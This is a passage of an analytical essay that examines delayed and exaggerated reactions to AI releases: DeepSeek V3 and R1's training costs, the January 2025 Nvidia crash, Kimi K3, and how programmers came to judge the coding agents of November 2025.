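DeepSeek stated directly below this sum that it covered only the official training of V3, not earlier research or ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. In ablation experiments, researchers remove or change one component at a time to see how much it contributes. The sum also doesn't include salaries.

The omitted costs are large. Nathan Lambert, who trains open models at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated them within weeks of the release in an Interconnects article, *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*. He thought pre-training experiments had probably used two to four times as much computing as the final run. DeepSeek's report also listed 139 technical authors. Lambert put the cost of running DeepSeek for a year at closer to $500 million than to $5.5 million, though he said he knew little about business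 costs in China.

The narrower claim about the final run holds up well. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied a general formula for training costs to V3's size and data, and got about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. (The same calculation came to only $2.9 million, because it assumed cheaper computing.)

DeepSeek saved computing time in several ways. V3 is a "mixture of experts", a model with many specialised parts, only a few of which are active for any one token. Each token uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned), or about 5.5%. DeepSeek also did some of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than the usual 16-bit ones but faster to process.

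A fair comparison is between one final training run and another. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, then the company's largest open model, took 30.8 million GPU-hours to train. At $2 an hour, that is about $62 million, or eleven times the cost of V3, which also did better on most tests. That gap is much smaller than the one people found when they compared V3's final run with the billions American companies were spending on data centres. In *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, Mok called that comparison unfair, partly because companies also use data centres to run models after training them.

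### Who reacted, and when

Some engineers noticed V3 before DeepSeek announced it. The company put the model's files online on Christmas Day without a description, and Willison, in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3-Base*, wrote that the release "looks very significant". A preview version had already come second on an independent coding test. The next day Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, posted that DeepSeek had trained a top-grade model "on a joke of a budget", using 2,048 chips for two months at a cost of $6 million. The trade publication Maginative quoted his post in *DeepSeek V3 achieves frontier AI performance at a fraction of the cost*. Before R1 came out, Lambert also wrote that V3's numbers had made many online AI circles "more or less freakout", which suggests that the two posts were not just isolated reactions found in hindsight.

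Investors in Nvidia did nothing comparable. According to daily prices from the data service StatMuse, the shares fell 2.1% on 27 December, the first trading day after V3's release, and were down 4% by 31 December. By 6 January they had risen to 6.8% above their release-day price. They dropped 6.2% the next day, so a fall of that size could happen without news from DeepSeek. Some investors may have sold in late December because of V3, but any such selling had no lasting effect on the price.

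DeepSeek released R1 on Monday 20 January, when the American stock market was closed for a holiday. R1 is a reasoning model, which means it was trained to work through a problem in written steps before answering. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and science. Surface Area's *DeepSeek Flew Under the Radar*, a newsletter post from the day after the crash, traces the coverage. Technology sites such as TechCrunch and VentureBeat reported the release on the first day. On Wednesday, the Bloomberg podcaster Joe Weisenthal asked on social media whether anyone was changing how they valued AI companies or their equipment makers. The New York Times ran a piece on Thursday. By Sunday, many people on social media expected Nvidia to fall the next morning, and the investor Marc Andreessen had posted that R1 was "AI's Sputnik moment" (Fortune, 2025).

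| Date | Event | Nvidia's closing price | Change on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek releases V3 | $139.93 | – |
| 27 December | First trading day after V3 | $137.01 | −2.1% |
| 6 January 2025 | Highest close of the period | $149.43 | +3.4% |
| 17 January | Last close before R1 | $137.71 | +3.1% |
| 21 January | First trading day after R1 | $140.83 | +2.3% |
| 22 January | Weisenthal asks about valuations | $147.07 | +4.4% |
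| 23 January | The New York Times covers DeepSeek | $147.22 | +0.1% |
| 24 January | Last trading day before the crash | $142.62 | −3.1% |
| 27 January | The crash | $118.42 | −17.0% |
| 28 January | Partial rebound | $128.99 | +8.9% |

Surface Area later described Thursday and Friday as uneventful. That was true of Thursday, but on Friday Nvidia fell 3.1% and its trading volume rose by half. Some investors may have started selling because of DeepSeek that day. Nvidia's rise earlier in the week doesn't show what investors thought of R1, because the White House had just announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI data centres.

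The best record of who paid attention outside finance comes from the social network Bluesky. Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026), in *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*, counted posts mentioning DeepSeek by 17 groups of users, sorted by academic field or interest in AI. The groups closest to AI, such as AI researchers and computer scientists, posted about it a little more after R1's release on 20 January. Most other groups barely mentioned it until the 27th. Over January and February, 10.7% of the AI researchers mentioned DeepSeek at least once, compared with 5.1% of the economists and 0.4% of the marine biologists.

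Even among AI researchers, though, posting peaked only after the crash, on about 28 January, at nearly the same time as in the other groups. People post about what everyone is discussing, so the peak doesn't show when they formed their own judgement. The data also start on 1 January, so they miss the first week after V3, when the engineers' reaction should have been strongest.

Officials responded quickly after the market fell. President Trump called DeepSeek "a wake-up call for our industries", and on 4 February the Australian government banned the company's products from federal systems. The ban concerned the security of government data and had little to do with V3's cost.

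### V3's cost under R1's name

After Nvidia's share price crashed, journalists and investors began to attribute V3's cost to R1. That day, Fortune's *DeepSeek just flipped the AI script in favor of open source* (2025) described a model that DeepSeek had unveiled "last week" and claimed to have developed for far less than its rivals. That model was R1, whose cost DeepSeek had not disclosed. On 6 February, in *DeepSeek*, a podcast from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Sinofsky and Casado (2025) listed "an alleged $5.6m cost" among R1's features.

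*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still makes this mistake, putting R1's training cost at under $6 million. It also calls the effect on the market immediate, although it dates the crash a week after the release.

Bank of America made a different mistake when it called DeepSeek's cost claim "misleading" for excluding research, experiments, architectures, algorithms and data (PYMNTS, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*). DeepSeek had listed almost exactly these exclusions in its report a month earlier.

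DeepSeek put R1's own training cost at US$294,000 in September 2025, when a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper appeared in *Nature*. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* called this the company's first estimate. The breakdown in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) covers two models. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an experimental version, on 512 H800s for about 198 hours, then trained R1 on the same chips for about 80 hours. Preparing training examples took another 5,000 GPU-hours.

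(512 × 198) + (512 × 80) + 5,000 ≈ 147,000 GPU-hours

At $2 an hour, training R1 from the V3 base model cost DeepSeek about $294,000. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explained that this was on top of the cost of V3 itself. Together, the two cost about $5.87 million, so a reader who believed that R1 cost "about $6 million" was nearly right.

V3 accounts for 95% of the two models' combined computing time, and that part had been public since December. Anyone who assigns the whole cost to R1 will get the date wrong and conclude that investors took a week to react to news that was a month old. They may also learn to watch for launches of reasoning models, even though the useful number was in the technical report on V3, which is not a reasoning model.

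The two costs cannot be completely separated. DeepSeek used a model from the R1 series to produce some of V3's training material, and V3's total excludes the cost of that earlier model. The December report named R1. More than a week before anyone could download DeepSeek's reasoning model, Lambert took this as a sign that it would be "the real deal".

### Which model was the bigger advance

Two days after the crash, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that people were alarmed about the wrong model. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he called V3 "the real innovation" and said it should have caught people's attention a month earlier, adding "we certainly did" notice it. He was recalling this at a time when having noticed V3 early had become a mark of good judgement. He found R1 much less interesting as engineering because it essentially repeated what OpenAI had done with o1.

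Amodei did not think V3 was a turning point in training costs, however. The argument goes like this:

1. The cost of training a model of a given quality falls by a factor of about four each year.
2. A model as good as the leading American ones of 2024 should therefore have cost three or four times less by the end of the year.
3. V3 was somewhat worse than those models, which Amodei counted as another factor of two.
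4. On the existing trend, V3 should then have cost about eight times less than they did.
5. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's". An eighth of $40 million is $5 million, so V3 was roughly where the trend would put it.

Steps 1 and 3 rest on Amodei's guesses, and the answer depends heavily on the model chosen for comparison. V3 looks ordinary next to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not next to Llama 3.1 405B. Llama was only five months old when V3 came out, and at a fourfold yearly decline, the cost of an equally good model would have fallen by less than half in that time. V3 was better and eleven times cheaper. Either DeepSeek had beaten the trend by a wide margin or Meta had trained Llama inefficiently, and Lambert's remark that V3's numbers "made Meta look wasteful" suggests that inefficiency was at least part of the explanation. If so, V3 was stronger evidence of a gap between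 Meta and the best American laboratories than of a break in the trend.

Amodei had reasons to play down R1. Anthropic competed with DeepSeek and had not yet released a reasoning model, and the essay's main purpose was to defend export controls on chips. But Amodei guessed that producing R1 from V3 was "probably very cheap", and the $294,000 cost that DeepSeek published eight months later supports that guess.

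The case for R1 starts with R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained to reason using only reinforcement learning. The model tried to solve problems, and a program rewarded it for correct answers. Developers usually teach a model to reason by first showing it worked solutions, but R1-Zero learned to reason at length without them. If this method works generally, developers can improve reasoning wherever a computer can check the answer, without paying people to write solutions. A commenter on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a LessWrong discussion of Amodei's essay, quoted the team behind the ARC-AGI reasoning test, who thought R1-Zero "significantly more important than R1". The commenter wondered whether the large laboratories had already known this or Amodei was deliberately downplaying it. Nobody outside those laboratories could tell, because OpenAI had not published how it trained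 o1.

DeepSeek published its method. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the R1 paper for *Nature*, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that the company "basically showed its hand", which let others check and improve the work. By September 2025, R1 had 10.9 million downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, more than any other model of its kind.

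R1 also lowered what customers paid. Johnston (2025), an analyst at S&P Global, listed its prices as $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $15 and $60 for o1. This 27-fold difference was new in January. V3 was the more important release for training costs, as Amodei said, but R1 did more to lower the price of using a reasoning model and to spread public knowledge of how to make one.

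### Why investors took so long

Christmas explains some of the delay. Lambert pointed out that V3 came out while most of the Western AI world was on holiday. But investors had 15 trading days in January before the crash, and Willison wrote about V3 on Christmas Day. A Christmas break is also part of the story of the coding models released in November 2025.

Anyone could already use V3 free on DeepSeek's website in December, which weakens the explanation that R1 drew attention because it was free. Johnston suggests a better version, in which R1 was the first reasoning model many people had tried, because OpenAI charged for its own, and they compared it with the weaker models that other companies gave away. Amodei thought much of the attention came from R1 showing users its reasoning, whereas o1 showed only the final answer. This would explain why the public took to R1 after ignoring V3, but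 it would not have given investors a reason to sell shares in a chip maker.

Adoption of DeepSeek's app may explain the delay. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, dates the main price moves to 24–27 January, after usage figures and outside analyses had begun to circulate. By the 27th, the app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US download chart. Popularity alone should have raised forecasts of chip demand, because a popular chatbot needs chips to run, but it probably also made the cost claim believable. Few fund managers can judge a technical report, but they could all try the app, see that it was good, and worry about how little it had reportedly cost.

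Investors also watch each other. Surface Area argued that markets behave like herds, and noted that people on social media had explored nearly every angle of the story by the middle of the week. Waiting for others to sell can be rational. An investor who bet against Nvidia on the day V3 came out would have been down 6.8% by 6 January, because other investors weren't selling. After thousands of people predicted a fall over the weekend, selling early on Monday made sense even for someone who thought the prediction silly. Nvidia opened that morning at $124.80, so almost three-quarters of the day's fall had happened before regular trading began.

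The Bluesky study offers a rough comparison, although it measured posts, not trades. Its model separates direct responses, by people who began posting about DeepSeek when nobody they followed was already doing so, from posts by people who may have picked up the subject from accounts they followed. On 27 January, direct responses ran at 19 times the usual rate among AI researchers, who had already been discussing DeepSeek, and at 505 times among sociologists and anthropologists. The study also estimated a reproduction number, a measure from epidemiology that here means how many new posters each active poster draws in. It peaked at 1.46 among computer scientists but at only 1.03 among economists. These estimates suggest that outside news set off the discussion, which then spread by imitation.

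The journalist Timothy B. Lee, quoted in Aussienomics' *AI's Sputnik moment*, suggested a different cause. He suspected that traders had been tipped off about tariffs on Taiwanese chips, which Trump announced later on the day of the crash, though he admitted he had no proof. The theory would explain why the crash came a week after R1's release. But the tariff plan was public by the next morning, and Nvidia's shares then rose 8.9%, when the tariff news should have kept them down. Amazon and Meta, which buy enormous numbers of chips, had also gained slightly on the day of the crash.

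Adoption and herding together explain the week after R1 fairly well, but not why investors ignored V3 for the three and a half weeks before that. Perhaps few had read the report, or nobody had yet put the question to them as Weisenthal did, or they had read it and saw no reason for cheaper training to hurt Nvidia. A steady share price is consistent with all three explanations.

### Whether the crash was a false alarm

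The investors who sold were worried about demand for chips. If a company could train a leading model on 2,048 second-rate chips, its rivals might not need the hundreds of thousands they planned to buy.

Some people called this a mistake straight away. On 28 January Confino (2025), in *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff*, reported the view that the market's reaction was "overdone". Amodei found the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling", arguing that companies respond to cheaper training by building better models for the same money or more. *DeepSeek Debates*, published on 31 January by SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, noted that within a month people had gone from worrying that AI progress was slowing to worrying that it was too fast, and that both were supposed to be bad for Nvidia.

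The objectors were right about demand. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter of 2026, according to Taboga. Its share price rose from $118 on the day of the crash to about $221 in May 2026, according to StatMuse. But the recovery was uneven. On 28 January, the shares regained less than half of their loss, and by 3 February they were below their price on the day of the crash. Siegler (2026) recalled in *DeepSought* that they stayed depressed until the summer.

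Still, a 17% fall meant that investors thought a bad outcome for Nvidia had become more likely, not that they expected it. Suppose that cheap training, if it did reduce demand for chips, would halve Nvidia's value. Investors who had given this no chance and then decided it was one in three would mark the shares down by about 17%. The later growth in revenue doesn't prove that one in three was too high. The better evidence against the sellers is that people like Amodei gave the correct reason before anyone knew the outcome. The crash was probably a false alarm about chip demand. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called it "a massive overreaction in the West", but only a year later, with the benefit of hindsight.

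Alarm about competition from open models would have been better justified, though early. Taboga tracked traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send requests to models from many companies. The share going to closed models from the four leading American laboratories was 64% in the week of R1's release, 62% a year later and 23% in July 2026. If this shift was a turning point in use, it came in 2026. The four laboratories' traffic still grew almost fortyfold. Developers on OpenRouter are also probably more willing than most customers to switch to a cheaper model.

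Public attention to DeepSeek declined. Siegler reported that by January 2026 its app was outside the top 500 in the American App Store. On Bluesky, mentions of the company fell to a low level after the crash and had not made a comparable recovery by August 2026. People may have overrated DeepSeek, or they may have learned from R1 and no longer been surprised by a good, cheap Chinese model.

### Kimi K3 and a faster reaction

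Investors faced a similar event on 16 July 2026, when another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3. It ranked third on a widely used index of model ability, and this time the market moved almost at once. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, compared the two episodes in October 2026.

| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
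| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Semiconductor index (SOX) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| MiniMax | no data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | no data | −35.1% |

Taboga attributes the 2025 crash to news about how many chips AI needs, and the 2026 fall to news that one more company could supply a leading model. K3's price advantage was much smaller than R1's. Running the index's full set of tests cost 29% less with K3 than with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while o1's price was 27 times R1's. The firms that lost most in 2026 were therefore K3's closest competitors, two Chinese companies that also sold open models.

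Taboga warns against treating any of these figures as the effect of a model. Both periods were during an earnings season. In July 2026 investors were also marking down chip shares generally, and the war between the United States and Iran had flared up again. These events could have enlarged the effect of K3 or hidden part of it, so the falls are not even a reliable upper limit on that effect.

Taboga took the dates from market commentary, so the finding that investors reacted late to R1 and immediately to K3 partly repeats what commentators had already said. The R1 figures also start from Friday's closing price, which leaves out Nvidia's 3.1% fall that day. Measured from Thursday's close, Nvidia lost 19.6%.

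The two broad indices fell by almost the same amount in both episodes, although the news was very different, so it is doubtful that K3 caused much of the general decline in 2026. Zhipu's 35% fall is harder to attribute to war or earnings, because Zhipu had made the highest-ranking open model until K3 overtook it. Its investors seem to have recognised a direct rival within about a day. They had an easier task than Nvidia's shareholders in December 2024, who would have had to find a figure in a technical report and then work out whether cheaper training would reduce or increase demand for chips.

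## The coding models of November 2025: judged on the day and six weeks later

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, along with improvements to Claude Code, its coding agent (a program that lets a language model write, run and correct software over many steps). Programmers could try the model on their own work that day, which should have made it easier to judge than a cost figure in DeepSeek's technical report. By February 2026, several well-known programmers were saying that coding agents had begun to work in November or December. Yet one expert who had spent the whole weekend before the release using the model could not confidently tell it from the previous one.

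That expert was Simon Willison, the programmer who had noticed DeepSeek V3 on Christmas Day 2024. He regularly publishes notes on new models, so readers can compare what he remembers about Opus 4.5 with what he wrote at the time.

### Willison's verdicts, from November to November

Anthropic gave Willison early access to Opus 4.5, which he used in Claude Code to rework sqlite-utils, his own database tool. In two days the model did most of the work on 20 sets of changes, which added 2,022 lines and deleted 1,173. His access ended with some jobs unfinished, so he went back to the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. Willison (2025) wrote in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* that after the switch he "kept on working at the same pace". He called Opus 4.5 clearly excellent, but couldn't say with confidence that his work had shown a meaningful difference between the two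 models.

Three weeks later, Willison asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2, running in the company's coding agent Codex, to translate an HTML parser (software that reads the code of web pages) from Python into JavaScript. The agent could check its work against 9,200 existing tests. The job took four and a half hours and very little prompting. Willison (2025) wrote in *I ported JustHTML from Python to JavaScript with Codex CLI and GPT-5.2* that it "worked beyond my expectations".

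That success made him curious about how much he could do from his phone, so he used Claude Code on it to translate another program, which mostly worked. In his annual review on 31 December, Willison (2025) wrote that over the past month he had grown confident enough in Opus 4.5 to use it for code he meant to keep. He still named Claude Code's launch in February as the most impactful event of the year.

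On 4 January 2026, 41 days after the release of Opus 4.5, Willison (2026) wrote that GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 "represent an inflection point". He meant that small improvements had tipped the models across an "invisible capability line", and many harder coding problems had become solvable.

Willison (2026) gave his fullest account in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, on the anniversary of the release. With hindsight, he called Opus 4.5 "a consequential model". He remembered it as the first model he had used with Claude Code "where the default result was generally the right thing". Before that, he recalled, he had to correct Claude Code too often to make it his "daily driver".

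The last detail conflicts with what he wrote at the time. In *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle*, published on 5 October 2025, seven weeks before Opus 4.5, Willison (2025) listed Claude Code running Sonnet 4.5 first among his "daily drivers". He also credited Claude 4 and GPT-5, both released earlier that year, with making coding agents effective. He may have used "daily driver" more strictly in 2026, to mean an agent he could trust with most of his work. But the later account also leaves out the weekend when he switched back to Sonnet 4.5 without slowing down.

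Willison's change of mind between November and January came mostly from using the models differently. He also had some new evidence, a chart in his annual review showing that Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take people nearly five hours, but he doubted that the trend would last. In November he had supervised the model through revisions to a program he knew well, whereas in December he handed over whole projects and let the agents find their own mistakes by running tests. The differences between his January and November 2026 accounts look more like changes in memory. In the later account he leaves out GPT-5.2, which had given him his first recorded surprise, and names GPT-5.1 instead.

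### Whether it was November or December

The release dates here come from Willison's (2026) posts from the time, which he keeps on a page about the November inflection. OpenAI announced GPT-5.1 on 12 November. Google followed with Gemini 3 Pro on the 18th, OpenAI with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the 19th, and Anthropic with Opus 4.5 on the 24th. GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December.

Willison's January note, which refers to "GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 in November", either gets one date wrong or means November to apply only to Opus. In May, the software author Martin Fowler quoted from the note and wrote that OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in November (Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*). Fowler probably took the date from Willison, so the two accounts shouldn't count as independent. Later that month, Willison corrected the story in a talk, giving the OpenAI models as GPT-5.1 and its Codex-Max version (Willison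 (2026), in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*).

| Who | Written | When the change came | Models credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willison | 5 October 2025 | "the past few months" | Claude 4, GPT-5 |
| Willison | 4 January 2026 | November | Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 |
| Paul Ford | February 2026 | November | Claude Code |
| Andrej Karpathy | February 2026 | December | none named |
| Fowler | May 2026 | November | Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 |
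| Willison | September 2026 | November | Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 |

(The last row comes from Willison (2026), *2026 in LLMs (so far)*.)

Karpathy, the OpenAI founding member who had admired V3's small budget, was the most emphatic. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, he said programming had changed "not gradually" but "specifically this last December", and that coding agents "basically didn't work" before then. But according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, he said in January that he had gone from 80% manual coding and 20% agents in November to the reverse in December. These figures suggest a less abrupt change, since the agents already worked well enough in November to do a fifth of his coding.

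His reversal since October was also less sharp than it looks. That month he said of AI agents that "they just don't work", but The Decoder reports that his complaints included poor memory and trouble using computers, which go well beyond programming. He could have held that view of agents in general while finding them useful for code.

In a New York Times article that Willison quotes, Ford, a writer and former head of a software firm, said that Claude Code "suddenly got much better" in November. He said he had since been finishing side projects he had set aside for a decade or more, and estimated that he would once have paid $25,000 for the work an agent did on his personal website.

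Karpathy and Ford may both be right about their own experience, since Karpathy was describing when his habits changed and Ford was describing when the tool changed. Willison's record from the time fits December better than November, because his first surprise and his growing confidence in Opus 4.5 both came in December.

Another weakness of the February accounts as evidence about Opus 4.5 is that programmers were using newer models by then. Max Woolf, a data scientist who had been sceptical of coding agents, wrote that month that "Opus 4.5 (and the models that came after it)" were an order of magnitude better than models from a few months earlier. He was explaining his frustration with Opus 4.6 and Codex 5.3. A user whose opinion rose a little with each release could easily credit all of the improvement to the release that first caught their attention.

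Other programmers described a change over several months rather than a single break. In *Software Engineering in 2026*, dated 29 December 2025, Congdon (2025) described a change in skills and mindset that had been "accelerating for a few months". *An AI Odyssey, Part 4*, a post on the mathematician John D. Cook's blog, reports big improvements in the summer of 2025 and again in December and January. Its writer estimated that agents had helped with 20% of their coding effort in August and about 60% by the time of the post.

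Adam Tornhill, a programmer of almost four decades whom Fowler also quotes, recalled, "Sometime in late 2025, I wrote my final lines of code." He added that he wasn't aware of it at the time. His recollection is one of Danto's narrative sentences, because whether those lines were his last depended on what he did in the following months.

### How a small gain makes a long task feasible

An agent that is slightly more reliable at each step can be much more reliable over a long task. Suppose a task takes *n* steps, the agent gets each one right with probability *p*, and a single uncorrected mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent of each other, then:

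chance of finishing the task = *p* × *p* × … × *p* = *p*ⁿ

With 50 steps and 98% reliability per step, the agent's chance of success is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Raising reliability by just 1.5 percentage points, to 99.5%, increases that chance to 0.995⁵⁰, or about 78%, so the agent goes from usually failing to usually succeeding.

| Reliability per step | 5 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps | Steps at which success falls to half |
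|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 90% | 36% | 2% | 34 |
| 99% | 95% | 61% | 13% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 98% | 78% | 37% | 138 |

Coding agents work in long chains, and Willison noted that they need a model that can call tools reliably "dozens if not hundreds of times" in a session. The example also fits a customer report that Anthropic published with Opus 4.5, which described 50% to 75% fewer errors in calling tools and building software. Raising the success rate from 98% to 99% cuts errors by 50%, and raising it from 98% to 99.5% cuts them by 75%.

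Agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, so *p* is best understood as the chance that a step leaves no lasting damage. This may be why tests helped so much in December. An agent that runs 9,200 tests can find errors that would otherwise spoil the result, which makes it more reliable even if the model stays the same. Willison had therefore improved the odds both by using newer models and by choosing jobs that came with tests.

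A programmer supervising an agent over a weekend could easily miss a gain of this size. At 98% per step, an agent makes about one mistake in a 50-step task. At 99.5%, it makes about one in every four such tasks. A programmer who reviews each change and fixes the occasional error may work at nearly the same pace with either agent. The difference is much larger for someone who hands over the whole task and returns an hour later, because only the more reliable agent will usually have finished without a mistake.

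Willison admitted that he had also run out of good tests. He used to keep a collection of tasks just beyond what the best models could do, but newer models had solved them one by one. He wanted AI companies to provide a prompt that failed on Sonnet 4.5 and succeeded on Opus 4.5.

Benchmarks were little help in judging Opus 4.5. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real bugs in open-source software, Sonnet 4.5 had scored 77.2% and OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 77.9%. Opus 4.5 reached 80.9%, a record at the time, according to Neowin's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.5*. Users had no obvious way to tell what more they could delegate to a model that scored 3.7 points higher than Sonnet.

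The benchmark result also gives reason to doubt the more dramatic version of the reliability explanation. If every SWE-bench task were a chain of steps like the one above, the rise from 77.2% to 80.9% would imply only about 18% fewer errors per step. In the 50-step example, that would raise the success rate from 36% to about 44%, not 78%. The benchmark may understate the gain if many of the remaining failures came from unclear tasks or faulty tests, which greater reliability can't fix. But Anthropic chose which customer reports to publish, so the 75% figure is probably near the top of what users experienced. The arithmetic shows how a small gain in reliability could have had a large effect, but nobody has measured the gain in ordinary work.

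### Why a true claim looked like advertising

At launch, Anthropic had said something close to what users later concluded. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* reported that the company's testers found that tasks "near-impossible for Sonnet 4.5 just a few weeks ago" were now within reach. Willison quoted the passage a year later and wrote that it had "held up."

On the day, readers had little reason to pick out that sentence. In the same post, Anthropic called Opus 4.5 "the best model in the world for coding, agents, and computer use" and included about twenty customer testimonials. One customer praised its storytelling in chapters of 10 to 15 pages, another praised its work in Excel, and a third called it a breakthrough in self-improving agents. By Willison's count, the model considered best changed five times that November, among models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so programmers had heard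 similar claims several times in two weeks. Anthropic also didn't name the near-impossible tasks, so nobody outside the company could try them on both models.

A more specific result in the post was that Opus 4.5 had scored higher than any human candidate on the two-hour take-home exam Anthropic gives applicants for performance engineering jobs. But the post did not include the exam, and Anthropic noted that it did not test skills such as collaboration or instincts built up over years.

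Woolf (2026) was suspicious of the model because it was released just before Thanksgiving. In *An AI agent coding skeptic tries AI agent coding, in excessive detail*, he argued that companies usually choose that timing to bury something underwhelming. He had no family or friends in San Francisco to visit, and he spent the holiday testing the model anyway.

By February he had the same problem as Anthropic, and complained that it was impossible to say publicly how much better the new models were "without sounding like an AI hype booster". A true report of a large improvement sounds like an exaggerated report of a small one, so readers who have seen many exaggerated reports will reasonably discount both. In January, terabytest's post on the forum Hacker News, *Do you have any evidence that agentic coding works?*, described a gap between what others reported online and what terabytest could achieve.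 It was upvoted by 454 people. In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, Willison said that people could be forgiven for having held out against AI-written code in 2025, but predicted that its quality would become impossible to deny in 2026.

### What the Christmas break did

Christmas seems to have sped up recognition of the new models, whereas a year earlier it had probably delayed the reaction to DeepSeek V3. Fowler wrote that people who had been too busy with their jobs to play with AI had a couple of weeks to try the new models, and Willison gives a similar account. Programmers on holiday could give an agent a whole side project, with no deadline and little harm done if it failed. A small gain in reliability is most visible on long, loosely supervised tasks like these.

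The holiday also encouraged some overexcitement. Willison later said he had a short bout of "LLM psychosis", when he started wildly ambitious projects to see how far he could push the agents. One was a version of JavaScript written in Python that nobody needed, which he described as buggy, slow, insecure and half-baked. He quietly retired quite a few others. When he judged the models on 4 January, he was near the end of an exhilarating fortnight and did not yet know which of his projects would last.

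Even so, he and others kept using coding agents when they went back to work, and ten months later he still thought the models had crossed a threshold. The excitement may have made the change seem sharper than it was, but it can't fully explain it.

### Steady progress, noticed late

Coding models may have been improving steadily, with no turning point in capability, and programmers may have noticed several months of progress at once when they had time off. The Gradient Institute, a research organisation, describes progress in AI coding tools as "fast and incremental" and says this is partly why many outsiders missed it.

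The best data on the question come from METR, which measures what AI systems can do. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In January 2026 it published revised estimates based on a larger set of tasks (METR, 2026), and these support the opposite answer from the old estimates.

| | First estimates | Revised estimates |
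|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (7 August 2025) | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (24 November 2025) | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Increase over 109 days | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
| Doubling time implied by that increase | 102 days | 188 days |
| Doubling time of the trend since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |

The best models improved much faster than usual between August and November on the first estimates, but more slowly than usual on the revised ones. Both results are uncertain, because even the revised range for Opus 4.5 runs from just under three hours to just over twelve. In a post about the method's limits, one of its developers at METR (2026) admitted having no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. METR then found a modelling mistake, and correcting it lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20% (METR, 2026).

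Other evidence from METR also favours steady progress. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released five days before Opus 4.5, to be an "on-trend" improvement, with a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes (METR). If progress did speed up, it probably did so earlier. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the revised data, puts the improvement at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The next model, Opus 4.6, brought a bigger jump than November's. METR put its horizon at 12 hours, or about 7 without the tasks whose contents were public.

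METR's figures also seem to count against the reliability explanation. In the simple model above, cutting errors to a quarter roughly quadruples the length of feasible tasks, whether the user wants a 50% or an 80% chance of success. But METR's first estimate of Opus 4.5's 80% horizon, the length of task it could complete 80% of the time, was only 27 minutes, slightly less than the 32 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. These estimates depend heavily on the curve METR fits to each model's results, however. METR later found that a few failures on very easy tasks distort that curve, and that other reasonable curves can as much as double recent models' 80% horizons.

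Steady progress in capability could still have produced a turning point in use. Programmers have little reason to delegate a task if checking and repairing the agent's work takes longer than doing it themselves. As agents become more reliable, delegation starts to save time, and a small further gain can then change a programmer's whole routine. The reliability required differs between tasks, and METR notes that some need a success rate of at least 98% before automating them is worthwhile. This would explain why programmers with different work, and different patience for checking an agent's output, dated the change anywhere from the summer to December.

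Anthropic also charged less for the new version of Opus, at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, down from $15 and $75. On the same day, it removed special limits on Opus in Claude Code and gave heavy subscribers roughly as many Opus tokens as they had had with Sonnet. Some programmers who thought the models had suddenly improved may have been using Opus, Anthropic's most capable line of models, regularly for the first time.

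The evidence for a turning point in use is mostly self-reported and comes from people who write about AI. Use of coding agents was already growing quickly before the holidays. Anthropic said on 2 December that Claude Code was earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, and Opus 4.5, then eight days old, can't have been responsible for much of that. Most likely, November's models improved at about the usual rate, and that was enough for a group of experienced programmers to find agents worth trusting with long tasks. Many of them found this out in December.

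### Claude Fable 5.2

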